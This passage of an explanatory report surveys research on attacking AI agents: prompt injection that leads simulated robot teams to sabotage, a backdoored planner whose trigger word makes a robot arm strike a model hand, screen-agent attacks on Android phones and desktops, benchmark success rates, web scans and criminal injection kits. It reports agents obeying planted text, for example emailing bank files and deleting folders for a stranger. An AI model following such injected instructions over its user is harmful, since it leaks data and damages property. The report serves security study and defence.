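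The notice on the counter is the study's closest test of a printed sign that misdirects a robot, but no camera read it. LLaMAR can't recognise writing in its surroundings, so the researchers typed the words into the robot's list of observations. They call the resulting success rates an upper bound, since a real robot would misread some signs. The experiment tests only what the model does with a sign's text once it has it, so it doesn't measure how often a robot in a real kitchen would correctly read a crumpled label or a sign at an angle.

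### How far a false instruction spread

In the runs with two robots, Alice and Bob, the researchers put the contamination notice in only one robot's observations. When Alice received it, Bob joined in the sabotage in all five runs, but when Bob received it, Alice never joined in. With a third robot, Charlie, Bob and Charlie each took part in the sabotage in three of five runs when Alice received the notice. When Charlie, the last on the list, received it, neither of the others took part.

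Nagaraja and colleagues think this happens because the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reads Bob's notice. That conflicts with their description of the system, in which the model reads every robot's observations in a single prompt before choosing any action. The model may instead keep the first robot on the assigned task and give the extra job to a later one. When both robots received the notice, Bob performed about three times as many harmful actions as Alice. Five runs per condition are too few to decide between the explanations, and when the researchers repeated the test with a notice to Alice alone, Bob took part in three of five runs instead of all five.

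Whatever the cause, the spread makes an attack harder to trace, because the robot that breaks the mug may not be the one that read the notice. It can also hide the attack. In 13 of the 30 runs with teams under attack, the robots did the damage but also finished their proper job, so checking whether the food was in the fridge would not have revealed the attack.

The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. Bob's involvement dropped from three runs in five to none, but Alice still followed the notice, and the team still completed half of the sabotage on average. The robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks, so the researchers tried twelve reworded notices to influence Bob through these. Eleven failed, mostly because Bob stuck to his assigned task. The twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food he was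 carrying, and in one run of five he broke it after he had finished his work. In four of the five runs, the reasons the model gave for Bob's ordinary moves mentioned the invented contamination. Checking a log of those reasons might therefore reveal an attack before a robot does any damage.

### A trigger word planted in advance

The attackers described so far leave the model unchanged. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who tampers with the robot's planner before anyone uses it. This differs from steering a sound agent with false text, because the planner already contains the harmful behaviour and a secret word only triggers it. The team, from Binghamton University in New York, presented the work at a robotics conference in 2026.

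Robots often rely on a general language model on a central server, which the robots' owners can't alter. To adapt it to household tasks, a developer trains a small set of extra parameters, called a soft prompt, that the robot sends with each request. An attacker who supplies the training data or has access to the training itself adds examples that pair a nonsense word in the request with a harmful plan. The soft prompt is then trained so that the model produces normal plans for normal requests and the attacker's plan whenever the word appears. Inspecting the model on the server would reveal nothing wrong, because the attack changes only the soft prompt.

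The researchers tested this on seven openly available models, each with two trigger words. The triggers produced the complete harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the planners behaved properly at least 99.4% of the time, and in a simulated household they completed tasks about as often as planners nobody had tampered with.

An attacker might want to use many trigger words, so that no single odd word repeatedly appears before an accident. When the researchers picked ten words by hand, the planner also produced the harmful plan for up to 72% of unrelated words, which would soon expose the attack. When an optimisation procedure chose the triggers, that figure fell to 2.5%.

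They also ran the attack on a real robot arm with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand on the table. They asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger "herical" (Popular Science gives the trigger as "CF"). The arm put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and brought it down on the hand. The demonstration shows that a physical robot can carry out such a plan, but it gives no success rate for hardware because the percentages come from written plans.

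This attacker needs access to the training data or process and must later get the trigger into a request, which the researchers did by typing it. The second step may be easier with a robot that takes spoken orders, given Zhang's and Sugawara's attacks on microphones, though none of these studies combined such an attack with a planted trigger. Huang and colleagues mention other tampered planners that respond to a cue in the robot's environment, so the attacker wouldn't have to address the robot.

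### Checking a plan one step at a time

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a checker that reviews a robot's plan before the robot acts on it. The paper starts from the fact that a plan can be harmful even when each step looks harmless alone. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and, much later, after steps that don't involve the cup, serve coffee in it.

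PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. A second language model, the judge, then classifies each action in turn as malicious or not, based on the action itself, the current state of the room and the earlier actions. If the judge accepts an action, another call to the model updates the state of the room (for example, the cup now contains bleach) before the next action is judged. The robot stops at the first action the judge rejects.

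To test PROTEA, the researchers copied 750 ordinary household plans and added harmful behaviour to the copies, such as putting a fork in the microwave or throwing away a phone. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. Precision is the share of rejected plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge rejected.

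| Judge | Precision, whole plan at once | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan at once | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

For these three models, the step-by-step check caught no more attacks and raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged a robot for walking towards an object in another room, turning on a light after switching off another, or throwing away clean towels. Altaweel and colleagues think that a judge is more likely to rate an action as harmful when it looks at one action at a time. PROTEA helped the three weaker judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, which had missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when given each plan whole. It also helped with the hardest category, the loss of important items.

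A user would probably see worse precision than the table shows. Most requests to a home robot are innocent, so even a judge that rarely flags an innocent plan would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Someone who has to overrule the judge several times a day is likely to switch it off.

The judge also receives only the plan, the room and the list of possible actions, not the user's request. It can identify a fork in the microwave as dangerous no matter who asked for it, but it can't determine whether the user asked for the towels to go in the bin. An attacker who wants a robot to open the front door or point its camera at the bed doesn't need any step that looks harmful, and none of the six kinds of harm in the test data covers privacy or burglary. The researchers don't report running PROTEA on the plans that MuTRAP's triggers produce, though a plan to cut a hand is the kind of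 obvious harm the judges caught most reliably.

### From the laboratory to a home

The voice experiments used devices anyone could buy, but in favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues measured the range of their attack in a laboratory with background noise of 55 decibels, about that of a quiet office. Their command to turn on airplane mode on an Apple Watch worked every time in an office, 80% of the time in a café and 30% of the time in a street. Since noise weakens the attack, it should work best in a quiet place such as a bedroom at night, where a stranger would find it hardest to bring a loudspeaker.

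A Google Home Mini followed an order sent by laser to open the garage door in all ten attempts at 25 metres and in none at 27. The set-up used tripods, a telephoto lens and careful aim. The laser cannot reach a speaker that stands away from the window or has its microphones facing the wall.

Separate controls in the machine can stop an action that the assistant has already accepted. Sugawara and colleagues could unlock a Ford and start its engine through Google Assistant, but the engine stopped as soon as someone moved the car out of "park", regardless of who had given the order. This rule works for a car because nobody needs to drive one without the key. A robot arm used for cutting can't simply be barred from cutting, and a controller that limits speed or force can't by itself distinguish an apple from a hand. Popular Science reports that Nvidia is working on chips meant to interpret what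 is happening around a humanoid robot and stop it when conditions look unsafe.

A simulation can overstate or understate the effect of an attack. Nagaraja and colleagues' robots received the text of every notice perfectly, which makes the attack look more effective. But their simulator also let a robot slice an egg it had already smashed, so the robots scored 90% on a slicing task when they could have scored at most 75% in a real kitchen. The simulator also has no fire, so the knife in the microwave did no harm. GPT-4o-mini is also far less capable than the models that a company would put in a robot in late 2026. A newer model may be better at resisting a false notice, but it may also be better at carrying out the four-step sabotage that GPT-4o-mini usually lost track of.

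The Binghamton work uses real hardware only for illustration. In the PROTEA demonstration, a robot arm puts medicine in a box and throws the box away. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not that the checker would have stopped it.

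## Laboratory experiments on agents that work a phone or computer through its screen

An agent that works a phone or computer through its screen reads from a picture, unlike the robots in Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen. Any text in the picture can reach the model, including text the user can't see.

### From one screenshot to the next

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, describe how such an agent operates an Android phone. Its software runs on a computer connected to the phone. The user types a task there, such as "open WeChat and send a message to Alice", and a loop begins:

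1. The software takes a screenshot on the phone and copies it to the computer.
2. It marks the buttons and text fields with numbered boxes. It then sends the picture, the task and a list of earlier actions to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.
3. The model interprets the picture and chooses an action, such as tapping box 3 or typing "hello".
4. The software turns the choice into synthetic input, for example a tap at certain coordinates.
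5. The phone responds, its display changes, and the software takes a new screenshot.

The loop ends when the model marks the task as done, an error stops it, or it reaches a step limit.

Agents on desktop computers work much the same way. In the tests for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the model writes short lines of code that click a given point on the screen. It can also wait while a window opens.

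Working through the screen lets an agent use almost any program, even one not designed for agents, because operating systems mostly treat the agent's clicks as the user's.

A screenshot differs from what a person sees. It records a colour value for every pixel, so a model can detect text that is too slightly darker than its background for a person to notice. It is also rectangular, while many phones have rounded corners and a cut-out for the camera, so it includes small areas that the user never sees. These areas have enough room for a short instruction.

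The agent chooses where to tap from a screenshot, and the screen can change before it taps. If another window opens in that time, the tap lands on whatever is now in that place. A person can make the same mistake when a pop-up appears under her finger, but she sees it happen, while the agent finds out only from the next screenshot, if at all.

### Seven attacks on Android agents

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source frameworks for running phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They installed a malicious app on two phones, running Android 14 and 15, and tried each of seven attacks 20 times per framework. At least six of the seven worked on every framework.

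| Attack | Design fault | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | The agent assumes that its user can see whatever is in the picture | The model read the text | At least 18 of 20 for every model |
| Text under the rounded corners | The picture includes areas the user can't see | The model read the text | Worked on all five |
| Imitation login page | The agent can't tell which app drew the page | The agent tried to enter the user's login details | 20 of 20 on all five |
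| Altered screenshot | Another app can change the saved picture before the computer collects it | The model read the added text or recognised an added icon | 19 or 20 of 20 on four, not MobA |
| Intercepted text | The agent sends text to the phone over a channel that any app can listen to | The app captured private details | 20 of 20 on three |
| Recorded typing | Android reports typed text to accessibility services | The app captured a name | 20 of 20 on all five |
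| Command on the computer | The software inserts text from the model into a computer command without separating the two | The computer opened its calculator | 20 of 20 on four, not Open-AutoGLM |

The researchers tested whether six models could read the faint text at opacities from 2%, which is almost completely transparent, to 20%. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. Qwen3-VL-Plus failed once in 20 attempts at 2%, and AutoGLM-Phone, a much smaller model, failed twice. The researchers say that people can't normally detect text below about 5%, but they take that threshold from older vision research and report no test of their own with people.

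The tests with faint text, rounded corners and altered screenshots counted only whether the model recognised what the attacker had added, so "worked" here means that the attacker's message reached the model. They did not measure whether the model would obey it. The faint text, for example, was "This is a line of text", which contains no instruction.

The agents tried to enter the user's details on the imitation login page in all 100 trials. The researchers had asked them to log in to WeChat, and they tried to do so on the wrong page without any instruction from an attacker. The *Cloak and Dagger* study showed that people miss such tricks too, though a person might have hesitated.

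The calculator test depended on the agent typing what it read. To type on the phone, the software builds a command on the computer and inserts the text the model chose. In four frameworks, the computer could run part of that text as a separate command. The flaw resembles SQL injection, and the same kind of fix would work. Without that fix, words on the phone's screen can start a program on the computer, where Android's restrictions on apps don't apply.

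Zhang and colleagues combined three of the attacks in one demonstration against AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a WeChat message. A false notice in faint text led the agent to wait a few seconds before its next screenshot. This gave the attacking app much longer than the usual 50 to 500 milliseconds to alter the screenshot before the computer collected it. The altered screenshot included an instruction to type text containing a harmless command, which the computer ran. The app needed permission only to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. The demonstration shows that an agent can follow instructions its user never saw, but the researchers give no success rate for the whole chain.

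The attacker needs an app on the victim's phone, and the agent must be running. The phone's debugging connection, a feature meant for developers, must also be switched on, as these frameworks require. The frameworks are mostly tools for researchers and enthusiasts. The study didn't cover phone makers' built-in assistants, such as Samsung's Bixby, which control the phone in other ways. Zidong Zhang, the first author, told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using these attacks outside a controlled setting. The Hacker News also found that the faults behind the altered screenshots, the intercepted text and the computer commands were still in the frameworks' public code on 17 July. The researchers had written to the maintainers and received no reply.

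The researchers also hid text and icons in slight changes of colour, which people notice less than changes of brightness, and most of the models read them easily. They suggest that an attacker could do this without installing an app, by sending such a picture in a chat message and waiting for the victim's agent to take a screenshot of the conversation, but they didn't test this.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested attacks through content that other people post in ordinary apps. All five phone agents tested across its 1,111 cases were vulnerable. The attacker's goal affected the success rate more than the choice of app or model did. Lures that looked like normal guidance, such as a request to wait or to tap a link, succeeded in up to 88% of cases. The false notice in the AppAgent demonstration was a lure of this kind, where waiting helped the attacker although it is harmless in itself.

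### Computer agents on copied websites

On desktop computers, researchers have mostly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for comparing agents. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) has 864 cases, which combine nine ordinary tasks with 24 attacks, each in four versions. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install some software with the help of a forum page. The attacker can write only where any visitor could, so he adds a comment that presents a harmful step as part of the installation. The agent works on a virtual computer with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site.

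In the main test, the researchers placed the agent directly on the page with the attack, ran each case three times, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. It succeeded in 66.2% of cases with GPT-4o and 42.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using Anthropic's computer-use tools. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, 7.6%, assuming the user stopped the attack whenever Operator asked about it. All three systems are now old.

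The agents attempted more harm than they completed. GPT-4o began to carry out the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tried to send the user's files to the attacker, which took several steps, but never succeeded through the forum or the file-sharing site. It damaged data, which could be as simple as deleting a file, in 52% to 60% of cases, depending on the site.

This suggests that a more capable agent could be easier to exploit, since it would finish what the attacker started. Liao and colleagues later tested newer models on 50 of the cases that had worked best, and made the agents find their own way to the page. The attacks succeeded in 50% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% with Sonnet 4.5 and 83% with Opus 4.5, but only 50% with Opus 4.6, which recognised the attack in the other 25 cases. Greater capability therefore raised the risk until a model got better at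 detecting attacks. Because the researchers chose cases where the attack had already worked, the 83% is a poor estimate of how often an average attack would succeed.

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put an attacker's instructions in plainly visible pop-ups, chat messages and emails on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instructions told the agent to change files, disclose private information or send messages. Most people would notice these instructions, but the researchers assume that the user has given the agent a task and isn't watching.

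Attacks succeeded most often against agents confined to a browser. On the Amazon copy, they succeeded every time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For agents that could use the whole computer, the highest success rate was 51%, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Messenger. The two groups used different software and faced partly different cases, so the gap doesn't show that giving an agent more access makes it safer.

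Cao and colleagues also found that the attack worked better when it resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to her emails, but in only 17% when she asked just for a summary. Someone who uses an agent to join video calls might therefore be an easier target for a false meeting link than someone who uses it to compare prices, though nobody in these studies tested this.

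Benchmarks that repeat the same attacks don't test an agent against an attacker who changes his. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to cause and saw the agent's response before trying again. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user.

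Every model failed at least some of the time. In scenarios where the agent worked through a screen, 3.1% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several companies whose models were tested helped design the contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

### Files and accounts, but few devices

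The attacks in the Android study, *RedTeamCUA* and *VPI-Bench* targeted files, passwords, messages and control of the computer. None tried to switch on a camera or microphone or to operate anything in a home. The contest's screen scenarios involved pages for bookings, approvals and moderating posts. Its only attack involving a home tried to get an agent that calls tools directly to open a garage door.

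It is therefore an inference that the same attacks would work on a camera. The main reason to think so is that a screen agent uses the same kind of click for everything. If the calling program already has access to the camera, joining a meeting through a link takes one or two clicks, so it is closer to deleting a file than to the theft that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to complete. However, a developer could train a model to be especially careful with cameras, and none of these tests would reveal it.

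### What developers report about their own models

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. VentureBeat compared cards from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection rates for tools, coding, computer use and browser use, including results after repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors, which link its model to outside services, and Google published no such test. Most of the available figures therefore come from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that its models are more vulnerable.

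According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts. The difference may arise because Anthropic's standard safety training is, in the company's words, "likely less effective" in graphical interfaces (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*). However, Anthropic based that conclusion on tests with harmful requests from users, not planted text.

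The rates for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded in 2.0% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 20.0% rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that covered coding, tools and graphical interfaces, so these rates are not for screen agents alone.

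In Anthropic's separate browser test, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, and none did in 129 scenarios with the company's safeguards switched on. That doesn't prove the safeguards stop every attack. If each scenario were one independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test it reports. It also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

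Rates from different tests can't be compared directly, even for the same model, because the tests use different attacks, tasks and software. Claude Opus 4.5 gave in to 1.1% of the attempts in the contest's screen scenarios, and people with little experience made many of those attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single attempt in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. In *RedTeamCUA*'s selection of 50 proven cases, the rate was 83%.

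### Many attempts against one agent

A low rate for a single attempt can be misleading when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the result to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63%. An attacker can send that many emails, as long as nobody blocks him and the agent reads them all.

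The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Neither is quite true in practice. The published figures allow a comparison:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
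| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, and the error is largest after many attempts. One would expect this if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an invented example with ten scenarios, an attack works half the time in one and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts a success in over 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The real figure is 10%, because more attempts make no difference in nine of the scenarios.

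The average can therefore be too high or too low for a particular user. If her agent resists an attack because of how she has set it up, sending the same text again may never work, but a text that has worked once may well work again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks from their contest, at least half worked a second time on the Claude and GPT models, although these had been among the hardest to attack.

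*RedTeamCUA* ran each case three times, and its main results count an attack as successful if any of the three runs succeeded. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would correspond to 17% for a single run. The true single-run rate is probably higher, since some attacks succeeded in all three runs.

Attack success rates also depend on whether they count individual attempts or environments. Anthropic has tested its browser agents with an automated attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment, and reports that 8.0% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without additional safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded must be at least as high, and could be much higher.

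### Attacks that adapt

Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from failures. If the agent ignores one wording, the attacker can try another, so the chance of success may rise over successive attempts. In the contest, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, but for some models they rose faster once participants had found an effective approach. One template told the agent it was inside a simulation and, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

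Old attacks are therefore a weak test of a new model. The organisers of the contest gave each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. A later model may do well against similar attacks because its developer has trained it on them, but still fail against a new one. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods have easily defeated defences that had a 0% attack success rate in earlier tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning that the tests no longer reveal much about how models differ. OpenAI responded by training another model to invent new attacks.

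A real attacker usually learns less from a failure than a contestant does. The contestants saw the agent's response within moments, but a stranger who emails Ana can't see whether her agent ignored his message, asked her about it or never opened it. He could install the same agent on his own computer and practise until an attack worked, but he would still have to guess which programs she uses and what she will ask her agent to do.

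## What has been seen outside the laboratory

In 2026 several teams looked for the traces attackers leave when they post attack text on public web pages, sell it to other criminals or get malicious programs into people's browsers. Attackers who only practise on their own copy of an agent leave nothing for researchers to find.

### Instructions planted in live web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches to exclude pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per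 million. The pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

Most of these instructions are little like the attacks on Gemini or Atlas. The most widespread template was an instruction to the model to return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Only 220, fewer than 2%, came from users of a site, for example in comments, where the attacker in *RedTeamCUA* placed his text.

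Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey text of this kind, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance reached 8% among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The models only had to write a summary, so the trials don't show what an agent with tools would have done.

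Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It also first searched for known phrases, then used Gemini to sort the matches by intent and had people check the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some told the agent to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought these were too simple to succeed. It found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

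Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the number for either month, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, gives a more alarming account, describing the technique as "actively weaponized". It presents 12 live cases from the company's monitoring data. One was a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden instructions for AI ad-review systems to approve it. Other pages were designed to make an agent send money or reveal sensitive information. In the data as a whole, the most common aim was to produce nonsense output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

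Unit 42 rated the severity of these cases by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. It knew of no confirmed case in which planted text had fooled an ad-checking system in use. Its evidence is therefore compatible with Google's, despite the difference in tone. People are putting hostile instructions on the web, but a scan of web pages can't show whether an agent followed them.

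These scans also miss the places where the attacks on Gemini began, because Common Crawl contains no private email, calendars or chat messages. It also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A search for familiar phrases would probably also miss text like Yair's, which he disguised to fit the victim's conversation. The counts therefore cover only fairly obvious instructions on public pages, and the true number of planted instructions must be higher.

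### Tools for sale

Proofpoint, a security company that monitors closed criminal forums, reported in July 2026 that sellers there were advertising software for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. According to its *Notes from Underground*, the software generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with instructions inside them.

The emails hide the instructions in white text on a white background. One of the PDFs looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an order to send all spreadsheets to an address. No antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the file, but Proofpoint isn't sure that an agent would read the order where the seller put it. Criminals also plan to hide instructions in advertisements, for example in an image's description, so that the instructions load on websites the criminals don't control.

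The calendar invitation resembles the one Nassi and colleagues used. It appears in the victim's calendar before she accepts it, and its instructions are disguised as a meeting agenda. They tell the agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

All of Proofpoint's examples target documents, financial data or passwords, and none involves operating a camera or anything in a home. This makes commercial sense, because stolen passwords can be sold and there is no obvious buyer for access to a stranger's boiler. The spouses, bosses and burglars on Nassi and colleagues' list of attackers have different motives and no need to advertise on a forum, so monitoring forums is a poor way to find them.

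An advertisement doesn't prove that the software works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. It also says the "vast majority" of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, with few observations of real attacks.

### OpenClaw's cameras and open doors

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant in which Luz found the login flaw, can use cameras directly. According to its documentation page *Camera capture*, the agent can take photos and record clips of up to a minute through iPhones, Android phones, Macs and Linux computers that the user has paired with it. Clips include sound unless the request excludes it. On a phone, the agent can choose the front or back camera. On a Mac, it can also record the screen and turn or zoom some external cameras.

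The operating system asks the user for permission before OpenClaw can use the camera or microphone, and OpenClaw has its own camera setting on each device. The setting is off by default on Macs, Linux computers and new Android installations, but on by default on iPhones. It is also on for Android users who installed the app before the setting existed, because the developers didn't want an update to remove access that people were using. To let the agent move a camera, the owner must add the movement command to a list of allowed commands and approve the Mac's new abilities.

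On phones, the app must also be open in the foreground, or the request fails. This strongly limits spying, because an attacker can't film through a phone that is locked or showing another app. But while the owner has OpenClaw open, the check passes no matter who initiated the request.

An attacker could steer the assistant with planted text or, if it is badly configured, log in to it over the internet. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many owners made it reachable from outside as it became popular in early 2026. Companies that scan the internet published very different totals:

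| Date in 2026 | Count by | Installations reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| February peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | 63,070 |

Censys searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page and found that the number of installations showing it rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that most of them still required a token, a kind of password, for access. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a University of Hong Kong security alert that uses OpenClaw's original name, puts the number without any login at over 900. That is a small fraction of the totals in the table, but anyone who found one of those installations could have given it orders.

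Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it found to be vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breaches. Those links are suggestive but don't establish that an intruder got in through OpenClaw. The flaw Luz found is better confirmed, since OpenClaw's maintainers rated and fixed it.

CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, attributes the fall after February to owners who updated the software or closed it to outside connections. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different companies, and differences in method may explain part of the drop. About half of the installations in the March count ran on servers of three Chinese cloud companies. A rented server has no camera, but the person renting it may have paired a phone with it.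 The scans detect OpenClaw but not the phones connected to it, so the number of cameras an attacker could reach is unknown.

### A journalist attacks himself

In February 2026 the journalist Robert Triggs tried to hijack his own copy of OpenClaw, as he describes in Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026). He installed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it a disposable Gmail account and some fake documents. The agent checked for unread mail every five minutes and summarised it.

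Triggs then wrote to the agent from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details. The agent searched his documents, chose a file that looked like a bank statement and emailed it back, though he hadn't named the file or explained how to send it. A second email asked the agent to delete the documents folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise from his wife, and it did. After a third, it downloaded and ran a script to solve an unspecified "IT problem".

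The agent used a small version of Qwen3 that Triggs could run on his own gaming PC. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini would just as readily send the bank details and run commands. GPT-5-Nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two of Google's cheaper Gemini models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation, though both started looking for the bank details. Triggs hit a usage limit before he could find out whether they would send them.

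This case report is limited because Triggs knew exactly how he had configured the agent and doesn't say how many attempts he made on each model. He used small models that people choose because they are cheap to run, and he didn't try to use a camera. But he attacked an assistant that people were installing, while it did an ordinary scheduled job, and his emails were plain requests with no technical tricks. Nobody was at the keyboard when the mail arrived, so the attack, unlike the one on Gemini, didn't need the user to ask a question or say "thanks".

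### Fake assistants and malware with its own model

Attackers have reached many people with fake AI assistants. Zargarov found 30 Chrome extensions that posed as tools for using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in a campaign that LayerX, now part of Akamai, calls AiFrame. The extensions had different names but the same code, and they connected to the same servers. Together they had more than 260,000 users, about two-thirds of them on three extensions. That total appears to be a sum of installations, so it would count a person with two of the extensions twice.

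When the user opened the extension that Zargarov examined in detail, it covered the current web page with a frame that looked like the assistant's own interface and was loaded from the operators' server. The frame could get the text of the page underneath through the extension, even if the page required a login. Fifteen of the extensions also read messages displayed in Gmail, and could send them to the operators when the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply. Because most of the program was on the server, the operators could change its behaviour without submitting new code to Google for review.

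Zargarov also found code that let the server command the extension to start speech recognition and return a transcript of what the microphone picked up. She doesn't claim that the operators used it or overheard anyone, and she notes that browser permissions might have prevented it in some cases. Proving that they used it would require something like captured traffic in which the server requests a transcript and receives one. But someone who believes she has installed an AI assistant might well let it use the microphone.

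The AiFrame extensions were spyware in disguise. They didn't hijack an agent and would have worked in a browser without an assistant. The campaign is still relevant to BragJack and similar attacks, because their forged commands require a malicious extension in the victim's browser. AiFrame's operators got their extensions into hundreds of thousands of browsers, and when Google removed one from its store, they published an identical copy under a new name within two weeks.

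PromptSpy, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered in February 2026, uses a language model to operate a phone. The victim has to install it and turn on its accessibility service. PromptSpy then sends Gemini a written description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button, and Gemini returns where to tap. PromptSpy taps there, sends a description of the new screen and repeats the process until it has locked itself into the list of recent apps, where the user can't easily swipe it away. Malware authors used to program such taps in advance, which often failed because menus vary between phones.

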